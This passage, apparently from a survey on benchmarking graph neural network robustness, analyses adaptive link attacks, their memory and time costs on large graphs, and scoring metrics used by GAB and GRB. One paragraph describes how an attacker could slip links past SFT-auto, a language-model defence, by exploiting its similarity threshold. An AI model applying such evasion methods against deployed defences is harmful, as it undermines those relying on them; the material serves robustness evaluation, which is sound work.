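Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs their attacks produced. The developer of a new defence can run it on these graphs and compare its accuracy with that of an undefended GCN. If the defence loses its advantage on even one graph, it is not robust in the worst case, and the developer doesn't need to design a new attack to show this.

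Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that SVD-GCN would pass part of the test if it were a new defence and the collection lacked the graphs made to attack it. Those graphs contain links between hubs, which attacks on other defences had little reason to add.

The collection is also limited to two small citation networks and to changes to links, and its attacks target seven defences from 2022 or earlier. Each graph was built to attack the test nodes of a particular split, so a new defence must use the same splits for a fair comparison. Because the graphs are public, a developer could also tune a defence until it passes, without making it robust to other attacks.

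A benchmark can reduce these problems by adding the altered graphs from every successful adaptive attack and keeping some of them private. It should also store the attack code, because a graph made to attack one version of a defence may have little effect on a version with different settings.

### Newer defences and what still needs a person

The main benchmarks have not tested most newer defences with attacks designed against them. GAB includes RUNG, GCORN and NoisyGNN, all from 2024, but tests them only with attacks that do not account for their mechanisms. Guo and colleagues tested graph foundation models only against random damage.

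SFT-auto, the language-model defence by Lei and colleagues, flags a node's links only when more than half of its neighbours have a similarity below 0.5. An attacker who knew this rule could add five dissimilar neighbours to a node with five similar ones without triggering it, because five of ten is not more than half. The attacker could also add neighbours from another class that score just above 0.5, which the rule does not count. The link attacks that Lei and colleagues ran were not designed around this rule, so the defence's resistance to either method is unknown.

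Language models also make the second and third steps harder. They receive links as text in a prompt, so there is no simple gradient for adding one. The brute-force search still works in principle, but 13,500 predictions per change take far more compute on a model with seven billion parameters than on a two-layer GCN. A tester could use a GCN to pick the hundred most promising links that pass the defence's rule and try only those on the language model. This search would be weaker, and benchmark results that rely on it should be labelled accordingly.

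Software can automate the part of the work that needs only the model's predictions. The brute-force attack runs on any model that classifies a single node, and EvA's evolutionary search can look for combinations of links that a one-at-a-time search misses. But Mujkanovic and colleagues did not run the brute-force search on Soft-Median-GDC, because the defence's heavy preprocessing made the search too slow. For a defence like this, someone still has to read the code, find the component that blocks or slows the attack, and write a replacement.

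GRB and GAB have no tool for that step. GAB's code accepts new attacks, but a person has to supply them. A benchmark could instead require developers to submit an adaptive attack with each defence, along with a record of the replacements they tried and the accuracy after each. It should then run the brute-force search on the same target nodes. If that search does more damage than the developers' attack, as an uninformed attack did to RobustGCN in GAB, the developers must submit a better attack before the benchmark ranks the defence.

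## Testing on large graphs

Attacks need more time and memory as the graph grows. For a target with four neighbours, the brute-force search from the previous section tries about 13,500 link changes per step on Cora and would need to try about 850,000 on ogbn-arxiv. The gradient attacks FGA and PGD cannot run on ogbn-arxiv because they do not fit in GPU memory.

### Why gradient attacks run out of memory

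A GCN needs only the existing links to make its predictions. If each link takes two 8-byte node numbers and a 4-byte weight, the 1.17 million links of ogbn-arxiv take up 23 MB. A gradient attack must also score the links that do not exist, because it may want to add one of them. In the small example, the target averages 0.5 over three scores, and a faint link to a node that scores $s$ changes this average at a rate of $(s-0.5)/3$. That rate is nonzero for almost every node in the graph, so nearly every possible link has its own gradient. FGA and PGD store these numbers in a dense matrix, with a row and a column for every node and 4 bytes per entry:

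$$19{,}717^2 \times 4 \approx 1.56 \text{ GB for PubMed}, \qquad 169{,}343^2 \times 4 \approx 115 \text{ GB for ogbn-arxiv}$$

The two largest graphs below come from the same public collection as ogbn-arxiv. One links products that people buy together, and the other is a citation network.

| Graph | Nodes | Existing links only | Dense matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.77 MB | 1.56 GB |
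| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 23 MB | 115 GB |
| ogbn-products | 2.4 million | 2.47 GB | 24 TB |
| ogbn-papers100M | 111 million | 32 GB | 49,340 TB |

A dense attack holds several matrices in memory at once, each with one entry per pair of nodes, for example the links, the changes to them and the gradients. Geisler and colleagues put the memory needed at around 20 GB on PubMed and, by extrapolation, around 1 TB on ogbn-arxiv.

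An attacker who changes only one target node's links needs only one row of the adjacency matrix. On ogbn-arxiv, that row has 169,343 entries and takes up 0.7 MB. FGA therefore fails on this graph in GAB because of how the code computes the gradient, and a rewritten version could run.

### PR-BCD, a search through small blocks of links

PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) works like PGD, but at each step it considers only a random sample of the possible links, called a block.

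1. **Sample.** The attack draws $b$ possible links at random and gives each a strength close to zero.
2. **Update.** It runs the model on the graph with these links partly changed, computes the gradient for the $b$ strengths only, and raises the strengths that increase the loss. For a whole test set this is the tanh-margin loss described earlier.
3. **Project.** It brings the total strength back down to the budget, as PGD does.
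4. **Keep and replace.** It keeps the links with a strength above zero and replaces the others with new random ones. If more than half the block has survived, it also drops the weakest, so that it always replaces at least half.
5. **Fine-tune.** After a set number of steps it stops replacing links and continues with smaller updates.
6. **Draw.** It samples several sets of whole links from the final strengths and keeps the best set that fits the budget.

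Suppose the block holds four links, the budget is 1, and an update has raised the strengths to 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. Subtracting 0.2 from each and setting negative results to 0 leaves 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. The first two links stay in the block, and two new ones replace the others. Links already found useful are therefore weighed against new candidates at every step.

The search's memory use depends on the block size $b$, not on the number of possible links. On ogbn-arxiv, Geisler and colleagues used a block of 10 million. At 20 bytes per entry that is 200 MB, and the whole attack, including the GCN, took 4.3 GB. The block must be larger than the budget, or the attack cannot use the whole budget. A greedy variant, GR-BCD, avoids this condition by flipping the links with the largest gradients in each block and then drawing a new block. It rarely reverses a flip, which puts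 it at a disadvantage against defended models.

### How much of the graph the search sees

A block of fixed size covers less of a larger graph. If $N$ is the number of possible links and the attack replaces the entire block at each of $T$ steps, the share of links that it sees at least once is

$$q = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{b}{N}\right)^T$$

The attack usually keeps part of the block, so $q$ is the most it can see. These are the values for the settings that Geisler and colleagues used:

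| Attack | Possible links | Block | Steps | Share seen, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, whole test set | 194 million | 2.5 million | 400 | over 99% |
| ogbn-arxiv, whole test set | 14.3 billion | 10 million | 400 | 24% |
| ogbn-products, whole test set | 3.0 trillion | 10 million | 400 | 0.13% |
| ogbn-products, one target | 2.4 million | 20,000 | 30 | 22% |
| ogbn-papers100M, one target | 111 million | 2,500 | 30 | 0.07% |

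The attack can work with such small shares because it does not need to find the single best link. If $K$ links are about equally harmful, it finds at least one of them with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. On ogbn-products, with $q = 0.13\%$, this probability is 74% for 1,000 such links and 98% for 3,000. An undefended model on a citation network probably has many more than 3,000, because a link to almost any paper from another subject is harmful enough.

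Geisler and colleagues found that block size hardly mattered on small graphs, where PR-BCD was about as strong as the dense attack. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, where running more steps made the attack stronger. The sampling may also limit the attack more when the victim has a defence, because a filter that blocks all but a few links leaves a small $K$, and a random block may then contain none of the links that would work.

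### Attacking one node among 111 million

Using a GCN as the victim creates the next obstacle, because a single hub near the target can bring a large part of the graph into the calculation. Geisler and colleagues therefore attacked PPRGo on the largest graph. PPRGo averages only once, over the $k$ nodes that matter most to the target, as measured by a random walk that starts at the target, follows links, and returns to the target with probability $\alpha$ at each step.

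Let $P$ be the table of the walk's link probabilities and $R = (I - (1-\alpha)P)^{-1}$. The weights for target $i$ are then $\alpha$ times row $i$ of $R$. An attacker who changes the links that the walk can follow from node $i$ changes only row $i$ of $P$. If $w$ is the difference between the new row and the old one, a standard result from linear algebra, the Sherman-Morrison formula, gives the new weights without another matrix inversion:

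$$\tilde R_i = R_i + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,R_{ii}}{1-(1-\alpha)\,w R_{:i}}\; wR$$

Here $R_{:i}$ is column $i$ of $R$. The attack uses only the rows of $R$ for nodes that appear in $w$, and PPRGo keeps $k$ entries per row, so its computation grows with $b \times k$ regardless of the size of the graph. On ogbn-papers100M, the attack used less than 3 GB of GPU memory and took about 15 seconds per step.

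### What the 2021 attacks showed

Geisler and colleagues scaled attacks on a whole test set to ogbn-products, which has 2.4 million nodes. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN under PR-BCD with budgets of 5% and 10% of the graph's edges.

| Graph | No attack | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 82.7% | 71.3% | 64.5% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.6% | 35.1% | 23.5% |
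| ogbn-products | 75.1% | 49.5% | 46.5% |

On ogbn-products, changing about 2% of the links pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a model that ignores the links achieves.

The larger graphs look far more fragile mainly because their attack budgets are not comparable with those on the small graphs. The attack on ogbn-arxiv targets only the 29% of nodes in the test set, but its budget is a share of all the links. Geisler and colleagues estimate that this allows about four times as many changes per target as on the small graphs, so a 10% budget on ogbn-arxiv corresponds to about 40% on Cora ML. In a separate test on Cora ML, the GCN lost 35 points with a 25% budget and 52 points with a 50% budget. Its 47-point loss on ogbn-arxiv falls between the two, as expected if the budget explains most of the difference. A benchmark that compares graphs of different sizes should fix the number of changes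 per target node.

Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes on graphs as large as ogbn-papers100M, which has 111 million nodes. When the attacker could change a quarter as many links as the target has, the attack succeeded on about 90% of targets with an ordinary PPRGo and about 30% with a version that uses a smooth median. On ogbn-products, with half as many changes as links, the median version lowered the success rate from about 90% to 1%. These attacks ran directly on the defended model, which makes them better evidence than transfer attacks. But on ogbn-papers100M the search covered at most 0.07% of the possible links, and it could have missed working links if the median leaves only rare ones. Geisler and colleagues observed that 30 steps were enough on both graphs. Testing the median version with a much larger block of candidate links would show whether that also holds for the defence.

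None of the main benchmarks uses a graph larger than GRB's largest, which has 659,574 nodes. GRB can use larger graphs than GAB partly because injection attacks have fewer candidate links. Adding 500 nodes to GRB's largest graph creates about 330 million possible new links, which fit into 1.3 GB, compared with 218 billion possible links between existing nodes.

*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) cuts the candidates further. It studies attacks through machine unlearning, in which a model has to forget some of its data. The attacker's new nodes may not link to each other, and may link only to nodes within $k$ links of a target, on the argument that more distant nodes have little influence on the target. This restriction suits new nodes because the attacker can choose their features. It would work poorly for an attack on existing links, because nodes near the target in a homophilous graph mostly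 share its class, and the most harmful nodes to link to the target are usually far away.

### SGA, a search around the target

SGA also shrinks the search, but without discarding the distant nodes that make attacks effective. It considers deleting links that can influence its simplified GCN surrogate's prediction for the target. For additions, it considers nodes from the class that the surrogate ranks second for the target, since that is the easiest wrong class to reach. It scores these nodes by gradient and keeps as many as the budget allows. With 40 classes on ogbn-arxiv, this leaves about 4,200 nodes to score on average instead of 169,343.

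The memory saving disappears when the surrounding part of the graph is large. On ogbn-products, Geisler and colleagues found that SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB with three rounds of averaging and typically more than 32 GB with four.

### GAB on ogbn-arxiv

Ngo and colleagues capped the computing time at 120 hours, because tuning a model or attacking it on a single split could take longer. On ogbn-arxiv, only three of the seven attacks finished (L¹D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA), and only on two of the four undefended models (the GCN and GraphSAGE). GAB has no results for any defence on this graph. It also used only one split of the nodes, with three runs per result, so the standard deviations reflect variation between random seeds but not between splits.

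The next table gives the time GAB needed to find one link change for one target. These times exclude training the surrogate, which happens once and took at most 13 seconds on any of these graphs.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 0.002 s | 0.004 s | 0.13 s |
| SGA | 0.33 s | 0.33 s | 0.52 s |
| PR-BCD | 4.4 s | 3.4 s | 13 s |
| GOttack | 0.15 s | 3.0 s | 615 s |
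| Nettack | 0.37 s | 8.0 s | 1,256 s |
| FGA | 0.005 s | 0.28 s | Out of memory |
| PGD | 3.7 s | 158 s | Out of memory |

SGA takes hardly any longer on a graph 63 times the size of Cora than on Cora. Nettack takes 21 minutes per target on ogbn-arxiv, about 157 times as long as on PubMed, although the graph has only 8.6 times as many nodes. In theory its search time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so most of the increase probably comes from the implementation.

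Nettack could have produced some results within the cap. At these speeds, making one change for each of 50 targets in three runs takes about 52 hours. Each further change adds about 15 minutes per target in each run, so five changes take about 201 hours. Nettack makes its changes one after another, so a run with five changes also gives the results for one to four. The altered graphs do not depend on the victim if all victims share the same targets, but GAB chooses targets separately for each victim and has to repeat the work.

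Timings also depend on what researchers count. Geisler and colleagues report in their main text that training a GCN on ogbn-arxiv and attacking it takes less than two minutes in total. Their appendix gives 1.55 seconds per step, or about 13 minutes for the attack's 500 steps, because that figure includes the work before and after the search.

Memory figures need the same care. GAB lists 329 MB for FGA on PubMed and 331 MB on Cora, but a single dense matrix for PubMed takes 1,560 MB. The listed figures therefore cannot be the attack's peak memory use, which determines whether it fits on a GPU.

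### Why PR-BCD beat SGA in 2021 and lost in GAB

Both studies compared the two attacks on ogbn-arxiv, with opposite results. All the rates below are for attacks after training.

| Study and victim | Budget | PR-BCD | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geisler and colleagues, GCN | 25% of the target's links | 92% | 58% |
| | 50% of the target's links | 100% | 90% |
| Ngo and colleagues, GCN | One change | 23.33% | 36.67% |
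| | Five changes | 39.33% | 58.67% |
| Ngo and colleagues, GraphSAGE | One change | 20.67% | 40.67% |
| | Five changes | 28.00% | 71.33% |

The main difference is that PR-BCD attacked the victim model directly in the 2021 study but used a GCN surrogate in GAB, where its attacks transfer poorly to other models. SGA used its simplified surrogate in both studies. GAB's GraphSAGE results fit this explanation, since four extra changes gained PR-BCD only about 7 points, compared with about 31 for SGA.

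Mismatched architectures cannot fully explain this, because PR-BCD also did worse when GAB's victim was a GCN, although the surrogate and the tuned victim were still different models. The targets also differed. Geisler and colleagues attacked only nodes with enough links for the budget to allow at least one change, which means at least four links at a 25% budget. GAB's targets include ten hubs, where five changes can do very little. Including hubs would lower the rates of both attacks, but would not by itself reverse their order.

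Block size may also have played a part. An attack on one target should draw its block from that target's links. If it draws from the whole graph, a block of 10 million links on ogbn-arxiv contains only about 118 that touch the target, and a smaller block contains fewer. Running PR-BCD on both the victim and a surrogate, with the same targets and budgets and several block sizes, would separate these causes.

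A benchmark needs both SGA and PR-BCD. SGA is the strongest attack in GAB on ogbn-arxiv for an attacker without access to the model, while PR-BCD run on the victim model itself gives a tighter upper bound on worst-case robustness.

### Defences that take too long to train

A slow defence can exceed a time limit even on a graph where attacks run easily. GAB, for example, has no PubMed results for GCORN and RUNG. The hours below are calculated from GAB's average training times, the number of settings it tried, and the 150 retrained models it needs per split for one attack at one budget.

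| Defence on PubMed | One training run | Tuning, per split | Retraining for one poisoning result, per split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 4.4 s | 4 minutes | 11 minutes |
| GRAND | 93 s | 114 hours | 4 hours |
| RUNG | 4,265 s | 256 hours | 178 hours |
| GCORN | 4,605 s | 35 hours | 192 hours |

RUNG exceeds the cap during tuning alone. GCORN can be tuned in time, and an evasion test then needs only three trained models per split, or about four more hours, plus the time for the attacks. GAB's procedure evaluates evasion and poisoning in the same loop, which may be why the evasion results are also missing. A benchmark should run the two tests separately, so that a defence too slow to retrain hundreds of times still gets an evasion score.

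Missing results also distort averages. Ngo and colleagues call RUNG the second most robust defence on the citation graphs, with an average misclassification rate of 18.75% for one change. That average covers only Cora and CiteSeer, while GARNET's 18.89% also includes PubMed, where GARNET did better than on the other two graphs. On Cora and CiteSeer alone, GARNET averages 20.2%, so RUNG's lead grows from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. GAB doesn't show how the two defences compare on PubMed.

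Testing a slow defence on part of a large graph is a poor substitute for testing it on the whole graph. Geisler and colleagues note that GNNGuard's original evaluation used a subset of ogbn-arxiv with 20% of the nodes and 6% of the links. The average node in that subset has only about 30% as many links as in the full graph. This matters because attacks succeed more easily on nodes with few links.

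### What to require

A benchmark should include graphs of several sizes and run at least one optimised attack and one simple baseline on all of them. Otherwise, a change in results between sizes might come from a change of attack.

| Size | Example | What should run |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 nodes | PubMed | Every attack, including dense gradient attacks and Nettack |
| 100,000 to 700,000 nodes | ogbn-arxiv | PR-BCD, SGA and the baselines, with Nettack on shared targets |
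| About 2 million nodes | ogbn-products | PR-BCD and the baselines on a whole test set |
| Over 100 million nodes | ogbn-papers100M | PR-BCD on single targets, against models such as PPRGo |

The rules should state the time and memory limits, the GPU model, and exactly which steps count toward the time limit. A limit per result (one attack, one victim, one budget, one split) is easier to apply than a limit on a whole batch of experiments, and it lets runs with small budgets finish even when those with large budgets cannot. The benchmark should also record peak memory.

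The results table should give the reason for every unfinished run, such as out of memory, out of time or a software error. GAB marks runs that exceeded its resources instead of leaving the cells empty. Averages should cover only the graphs on which all the compared models finished, and each model's average should appear with the number of graphs it finished. A ranking over all the graphs can place a defence last wherever it did not finish, as long as the suite also publishes the ranking on the graphs that every model finished.

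When an attack reaches its limit before trying every target, the misclassifications it has already found still count. A suite that combines several attacks can treat the untried targets as not misclassified, and the result is still a valid upper bound on robustness. It should not use the same count to conclude that the attack is weak, because the attack never tried those targets.

For any attack that samples links, the benchmark should publish the block size, the number of steps and the share of possible links the search could cover. It should then double the block size, and separately double the number of steps, on each combination of graph and victim. If either change increases the damage by more than the variation between random seeds, the search was too small, and the test should continue with larger settings. This check matters most for the defences that score best, because a defence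 that works gets the same score as one whose few remaining harmful links the random search missed.

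## Scoring robustness

A benchmark designer has to reduce thousands of predictions to a few metrics, and the choice of metrics can reverse a ranking even when the attacks, graphs and models stay the same.

### The two basic scores

Let $b$ be the budget, $G'_b$ the graph after an attack with that budget, $V$ the set of test nodes and $T$ the set of target nodes. Robust accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly on the attacked graph:

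$$c(b) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \mathbf{1}\big[f(G'_b)_v = y_v\big]$$

Clean accuracy is $c(0)$. The misclassification rate is the share of target nodes that the model gets wrong:

$$m(b) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(G'_b)_v \neq y_v\big]$$

When each target has its own attack, $G'_b$ differs for each $v$. In GAB, $T$ contains only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. Ngo and colleagues average over 50 targets, three runs and five splits, so each rate summarises 750 predictions. Nettack's rate of 29.60% against a GCN on Cora, with one change after training, corresponds to 222 of the 750 predictions.

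If the targets are a random sample of the correctly classified nodes, and the attack does not correct any mistakes, the two scores are related by

$$c(b) \approx c(0)\,\big(1 - m(b)\big)$$

The misclassification rate therefore leaves out the factor $c(0)$. Suppose one model classifies 800 of 1,000 test nodes correctly and an attack flips 240 of them, so its misclassification rate is 30% and its robust accuracy is 56%. Another model classifies only 400 correctly and the attack flips none, so its misclassification rate is 0% and its robust accuracy is 40%. The second model has the better misclassification rate, but the first classifies more nodes correctly, even under attack.

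### The defence that deleted every link

GNNGuard cuts links between dissimilar nodes. In GAB, it cut every link in the Chameleon graph, where linked pages rarely resemble each other. None of the seven attacks then changed any predictions, and the misclassification rate was 0.00 at every budget. The rate was also 0.00 after retraining, because GNNGuard reduced every altered graph to the same set of unconnected nodes.

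A perfect score here means only that the model no longer uses the graph, and its clean accuracy may have dropped a lot. Models that do well on the original Chameleon use its links to recognise copied pages, which a model without links cannot do. The score does not prove robustness either, since an attacker who knew the rule could link the target to a page with similar features.

GNNGuard's results on Squirrel also look odd, because for most attacks the error rate didn't change with the budget. Five of the seven attacks each left it wrong on 35.73% of the targets after one change, with a standard deviation of 28.31 points, and for four of them the rate was exactly the same after five changes. Something other than the attacks may therefore be causing the errors. A control run with no changes would show how much of the 35.73% the attacks caused.

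The same question applies to GAB's lower misclassification rates for defended models on heterophilous graphs. The main text presents them as a sign that these graphs are more resistant, while the appendix presents them as a sign that defences such as GRAND and RUNG deteriorate on these graphs.

Misclassification rates alone cannot settle which reading is right. Suppose a defended model has 80% clean accuracy on a homophilous graph and 45% on a heterophilous one, which is roughly what a GCN achieves. With GAB's average rates for five changes, 40.82% and 23.33%, the formula above gives

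$$0.80 \times (1 - 0.4082) \approx 47\%, \qquad 0.45 \times (1 - 0.2333) \approx 35\%$$

The model would still be right more often on the graph that looks less resistant. The appendix may well be correct that these defences stop working properly under heterophily, but the evidence for that would be a loss of clean accuracy rather than a lower misclassification rate.

GAB also exaggerates these changes. Ngo and colleagues describe GRAND's fall from 19.05% to 3.33% as a relative decrease of 471.40%, but a rate cannot fall by more than 100%. They divided by the final rate instead of the initial one, which would give 82.5%. Reporting differences in percentage points avoids this mistake.

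### The strongest attack at each budget

Robust accuracy at one budget is easy to understand, but it depends on the budget and on the attack. The strongest results that Mujkanovic and colleagues kept at each budget form a curve that they call an envelope:

$$e(b) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A},\; b' \le b} c_a(b')$$

Here $c_a(b')$ is the model's accuracy after attack $a$ with budget $b'$. Attacks with smaller budgets also count, because an attacker need not use the full budget, so the curve never rises as the budget grows. In this invented example, the budget is a percentage of the graph's links.

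| Budget | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a GCN under attack 1 | 80 | 70 | 66 | 50 |
| Accuracy of a GCN under attack 2 | 80 | 64 | 65 | 60 |
| Envelope | 80 | 64 | 64 | 50 |

At a 10% budget, the stronger of the two attacks leaves 65% accuracy, but an attacker could stop at 5% and leave 64%, so the envelope stays at 64%.

In a poisoning test, accuracy depends partly on the random seed used in retraining, so the lowest accuracy over many attempts tends to come from seeds that happened to favour the attack. The benchmark should choose the strongest altered graph using one set of seeds, then report the accuracy of models retrained on it with fresh seeds.

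### Turning the curve into one number

The area under the envelope averages robustness over all budgets from 0 to a maximum $B$. As a share of the largest possible area, it is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{B} \int_0^B e(b)\, db$$

with straight lines between the measured budgets. For the GCN above, the three strips have areas of 360, 320 and 285, so the score is $965/1500 = 64.3\%$.

Mujkanovic and colleagues use this area for attacks on single nodes, where their attacks flip nearly every target by the largest budget. For a whole test set, accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows, and there is no natural place to stop. They stop at the point where a user would do better to throw the graph away. An MLP, a plain neural network that looks only at each node's own features, marks that point, because no attack on the links can affect it. If $a$ is the MLP's accuracy and $b_0$ is the budget at which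 the envelope falls to $a$, the relative area is

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \frac{1}{B\,(1-a)} \int_0^{b_0} \big(e(b) - a\big)\, db$$

with $b_0$ set to $B$ if the envelope never falls that far. An MLP scores 0% and a perfect model 100%. The maximum $B$ is still necessary, because a perfect model's curve never crosses the line and its area would grow without limit. A benchmark has to publish $B$ along with the score.

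Suppose the MLP has 60% accuracy. The GCN's envelope falls to 60% at a budget of about 11.4%. Its area above the 60% line is $60 + 20 + 2.9 = 82.9$. A perfect model's area would be $40 \times 15 = 600$, so the GCN scores 13.8%. The next table compares the GCN with the MLP and an invented defence.

| Model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | Area | Relative area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80 | 64 | 64 | 50 | 64.3% | 13.8% |
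| Defence | 70 | 66 | 62 | 61 | 64.5% | 11.3% |
| MLP | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0% | 0% |

The defence beats the GCN at budgets of 5% and 15% but loses to it at 0% and 10%. By plain area, the defence is slightly ahead of the GCN, and the MLP is only about four points behind both. By relative area, the GCN is ahead of the defence and the MLP scores zero. GNNGuard would also score close to zero by relative area on Chameleon, because its curve would be a flat line near the MLP's accuracy.

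The area under the curve gives every budget the same weight, so it does not remove the choice of budget, although Mujkanovic and colleagues present it as independent of that choice. A user who expects attackers to change about 15% of the links should still prefer the defence, so the benchmark should publish the whole curve beside the area.

The reference MLP also needs as much tuning as the other models. If a defence ignores the links but classifies nodes from their features with, say, 62% accuracy against a poorly tuned MLP's 60%, it gets a relative area of 5% at any maximum budget. The relative area is also uninformative where links hardly help. On the cleaned version of Squirrel, a GCN beats a model without links by only about three points, so it could score at most about 4.6% even if every attack failed, and random variation could easily hide differences between defences.

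In the 2022 study, defences with higher clean accuracy also had larger relative areas, so the study reported no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Part of this relationship is built into the score, since every curve starts at the model's clean accuracy. Plotting clean accuracy against the accuracy points lost under attack would be a fairer test for a trade-off.

### GRB's weighted score

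GRB uses a different summary, which combines several attacks at one budget. Zheng and colleagues sort the accuracies that the attacks leave from lowest to highest, $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$, and give the $i$-th a weight proportional to $1/i^2$:

$$s_w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i / i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i^2}$$

If three attacks leave 50%, 60% and 65%, the score is

$$\frac{50 + 60/4 + 65/9}{1 + 1/4 + 1/9} = \frac{72.2}{1.361} \approx 53.1$$

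The plain mean is 58.3 and the worst case is 50. The strongest attack has 73% of the weight.

The weighting changes the ranking on GRB's published leaderboard for its largest graph, the AMiner citation network. A graph attention network with layer normalisation has the second-highest plain average of the ten models, 65.45%. But its accuracy falls to 59.69% under the TDGIA attack, and its weighted score, calculated from the published results, is about 61.6%, which puts it sixth. The weighted score orders all ten models exactly as their accuracy under TDGIA does, so the worst case alone would give the same ranking on this leaderboard.

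The weighted score can also change when an added attack provides no new information about the model. In the example, adding a useless attack that leaves 79% accuracy raises the model's score from 53.1 to 54.2, while adding a copy of the strongest attack instead lowers it to 51.4. GRB's leaderboard in effect includes a useless attack, because its averages and weighted scores count the no-attack result alongside the five attacks. For the undefended graph attention network, this raises the plain average from 63.7% to 64.5%.

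Zheng and colleagues expect the weights to shift as people submit stronger attacks, and consider this an advantage because weak attacks then matter less. However, scores from different dates are comparable only if they are recalculated on the same attacks. The worst-case score behaves more simply, since a new attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

GRB scores attacks by the same scheme with the roles reversed, giving the most robust model the largest weight. TDGIA lowers the plain average of the ten models by 5.8 points but the weighted average by only 2.4, because it hardly affects the adversarially trained model that has the largest weight. An attack that breaks nine models out of ten can therefore look weak. The weighted average suits a search for attacks on the best defence, but not for attacks on ordinary models.

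### Why averages over attacks mislead

GAB summarises each defence by its average misclassification rate over seven attacks. A defence can score well by stopping most of them, even though an attacker needs only one that works. The table compares some of the Cora averages given earlier, for one change and a retrained victim, with the result of the strongest attack on each model.

| Model | Average of seven attacks | Strongest attack |
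|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 29.45% | 33.47% (Nettack) |
| RobustGCN | 30.15% | 34.40% (PR-BCD) |
| NoisyGNN | 26.07% | 29.07% (L¹D-RND) |
| GRAND | 20.78% | 36.80% (L¹D-RND) |
| RUNG | 18.81% | 22.80% (L¹D-RND) |
| GNNGuard | 8.22% | 10.27% (GOttack) |

Averaged over the attacks, GRAND is almost nine points better than an undefended GCN. Judged by the strongest attack on each model, it is the worst in the table, because the near-random baseline L¹D-RND succeeds against it far more often than the other six attacks, which reach at most 19.07%. The combined rate defined earlier, which counts a node as misclassified if any attack flips it, would be at least as high as the last column for every model.

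Average ranks lose even more information, because they ignore the size of each lead. Suppose one attack beats another by 1 point in four tests and loses by 60 points in a fifth. It gets the better average rank, 1.2 against 1.8, although the other attack causes 11.2 points more damage on average.

Ties can distort ranks badly. GAB's average ranks for attacks on GNNGuard, taken over Squirrel and Chameleon, range from 1.00 for L¹D-RND to 6.50 for GOttack. But on Chameleon all seven attacks tied at 0.00 in every test, and on Squirrel L¹D-RND always tied with at least three others. The published ranks exactly match those produced by breaking every tie in the order of the table's rows, where L¹D-RND comes first. If tied attacks shared the average of their positions, L¹D-RND, PGD, PR-BCD and SGA would all have a rank of 3.4.

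### Telling a real difference from chance

On Cora, with one change after training, PR-BCD misled a GCN on 32.13% of the targets (standard deviation 3.50 points), and Nettack misled it on 29.60% (standard deviation 5.19 points). The gap of 2.53 points is smaller than either standard deviation.

GAB's summary table gives the GCN's rates in percent but their standard deviations as fractions, while the next row, for GNNGuard, gives both in percent. The summary lists Nettack at 29.60 ± 0.05 and PR-BCD at 32.13 ± 0.04 on the GCN, whereas the full table in the appendix gives deviations of 5.19 and 3.50. Taken at face value, the summary shows PR-BCD winning by about fifty standard deviations, but the gap is smaller than either deviation in the appendix.

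The standard deviation measures how much the runs differ from each other, and a gap smaller than one deviation can still be real if there are enough runs. The uncertainty of an average is its standard error, the deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent runs. With 15 runs per attack, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5.19^2}{15} + \frac{3.50^2}{15}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

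so the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 2. Even this is generous, because the 15 runs use only five splits, and runs on the same split resemble each other.

Pairing the attacks, by running both on the same split and the same trained victim model, gives a much more precise comparison from the same number of runs. Some splits make every attack look strong, for example because the training nodes happen to be uninformative, and this variation cancels out in the difference between the paired results. The rates in this table are invented.

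| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 | 30.0 | 4.7 |
| Attack B | 26 | 30 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 32.4 | 4.8 |
| Difference | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Without pairing, the standard error of the gap is 3.0 points, so the gap of 2.4 could easily be chance. With pairing, the standard error is $0.55/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.25$, and the gap is almost ten times that. With five splits, a paired t-test requires a ratio of about 2.8 for significance at the 5% level.

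Because both attacks target the same nodes, they can be compared node by node. Of the 750 predictions, Nettack flipped 222 and PR-BCD flipped 241. Only the nodes that one attack flips and the other doesn't help show which is stronger. Let $n_1$ be the number that only Nettack flips and $n_2$ the number that only PR-BCD flips. If the attacks were equally strong, $n_2 - n_1$ would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n_1 + n_2}$. With $n_1 = 10$ and $n_2 = 29$, the difference of 19 is about 3.0 standard deviations. With $n_1 = 100$ and $n_2 = 119$, it is only 1.3. Both cases give the same published success rates, so a benchmark has to publish the result for every node.

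GAB improves on earlier papers by using the same splits for all models, but it picks target nodes separately for each victim, so two defences cannot be compared node by node. With a shared set of targets, some victims would misclassify a few before any attack. The benchmark should count those as errors and report the share of targets still classified correctly after the attack, as Mujkanovic and colleagues do, so that the score also includes any loss of clean accuracy.

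Five random splits of one graph overlap heavily. If each test set contains 80% of the nodes, two test sets share about 80% of their nodes. A small standard error, even for paired differences, therefore supports a claim about this graph but not about citation networks in general, which would require evidence from more graphs. When a table compares seven attacks, an attack that narrowly ranks first does so partly by luck. The benchmark should mark an attack as tied with the leader if their paired difference could be due to chance.

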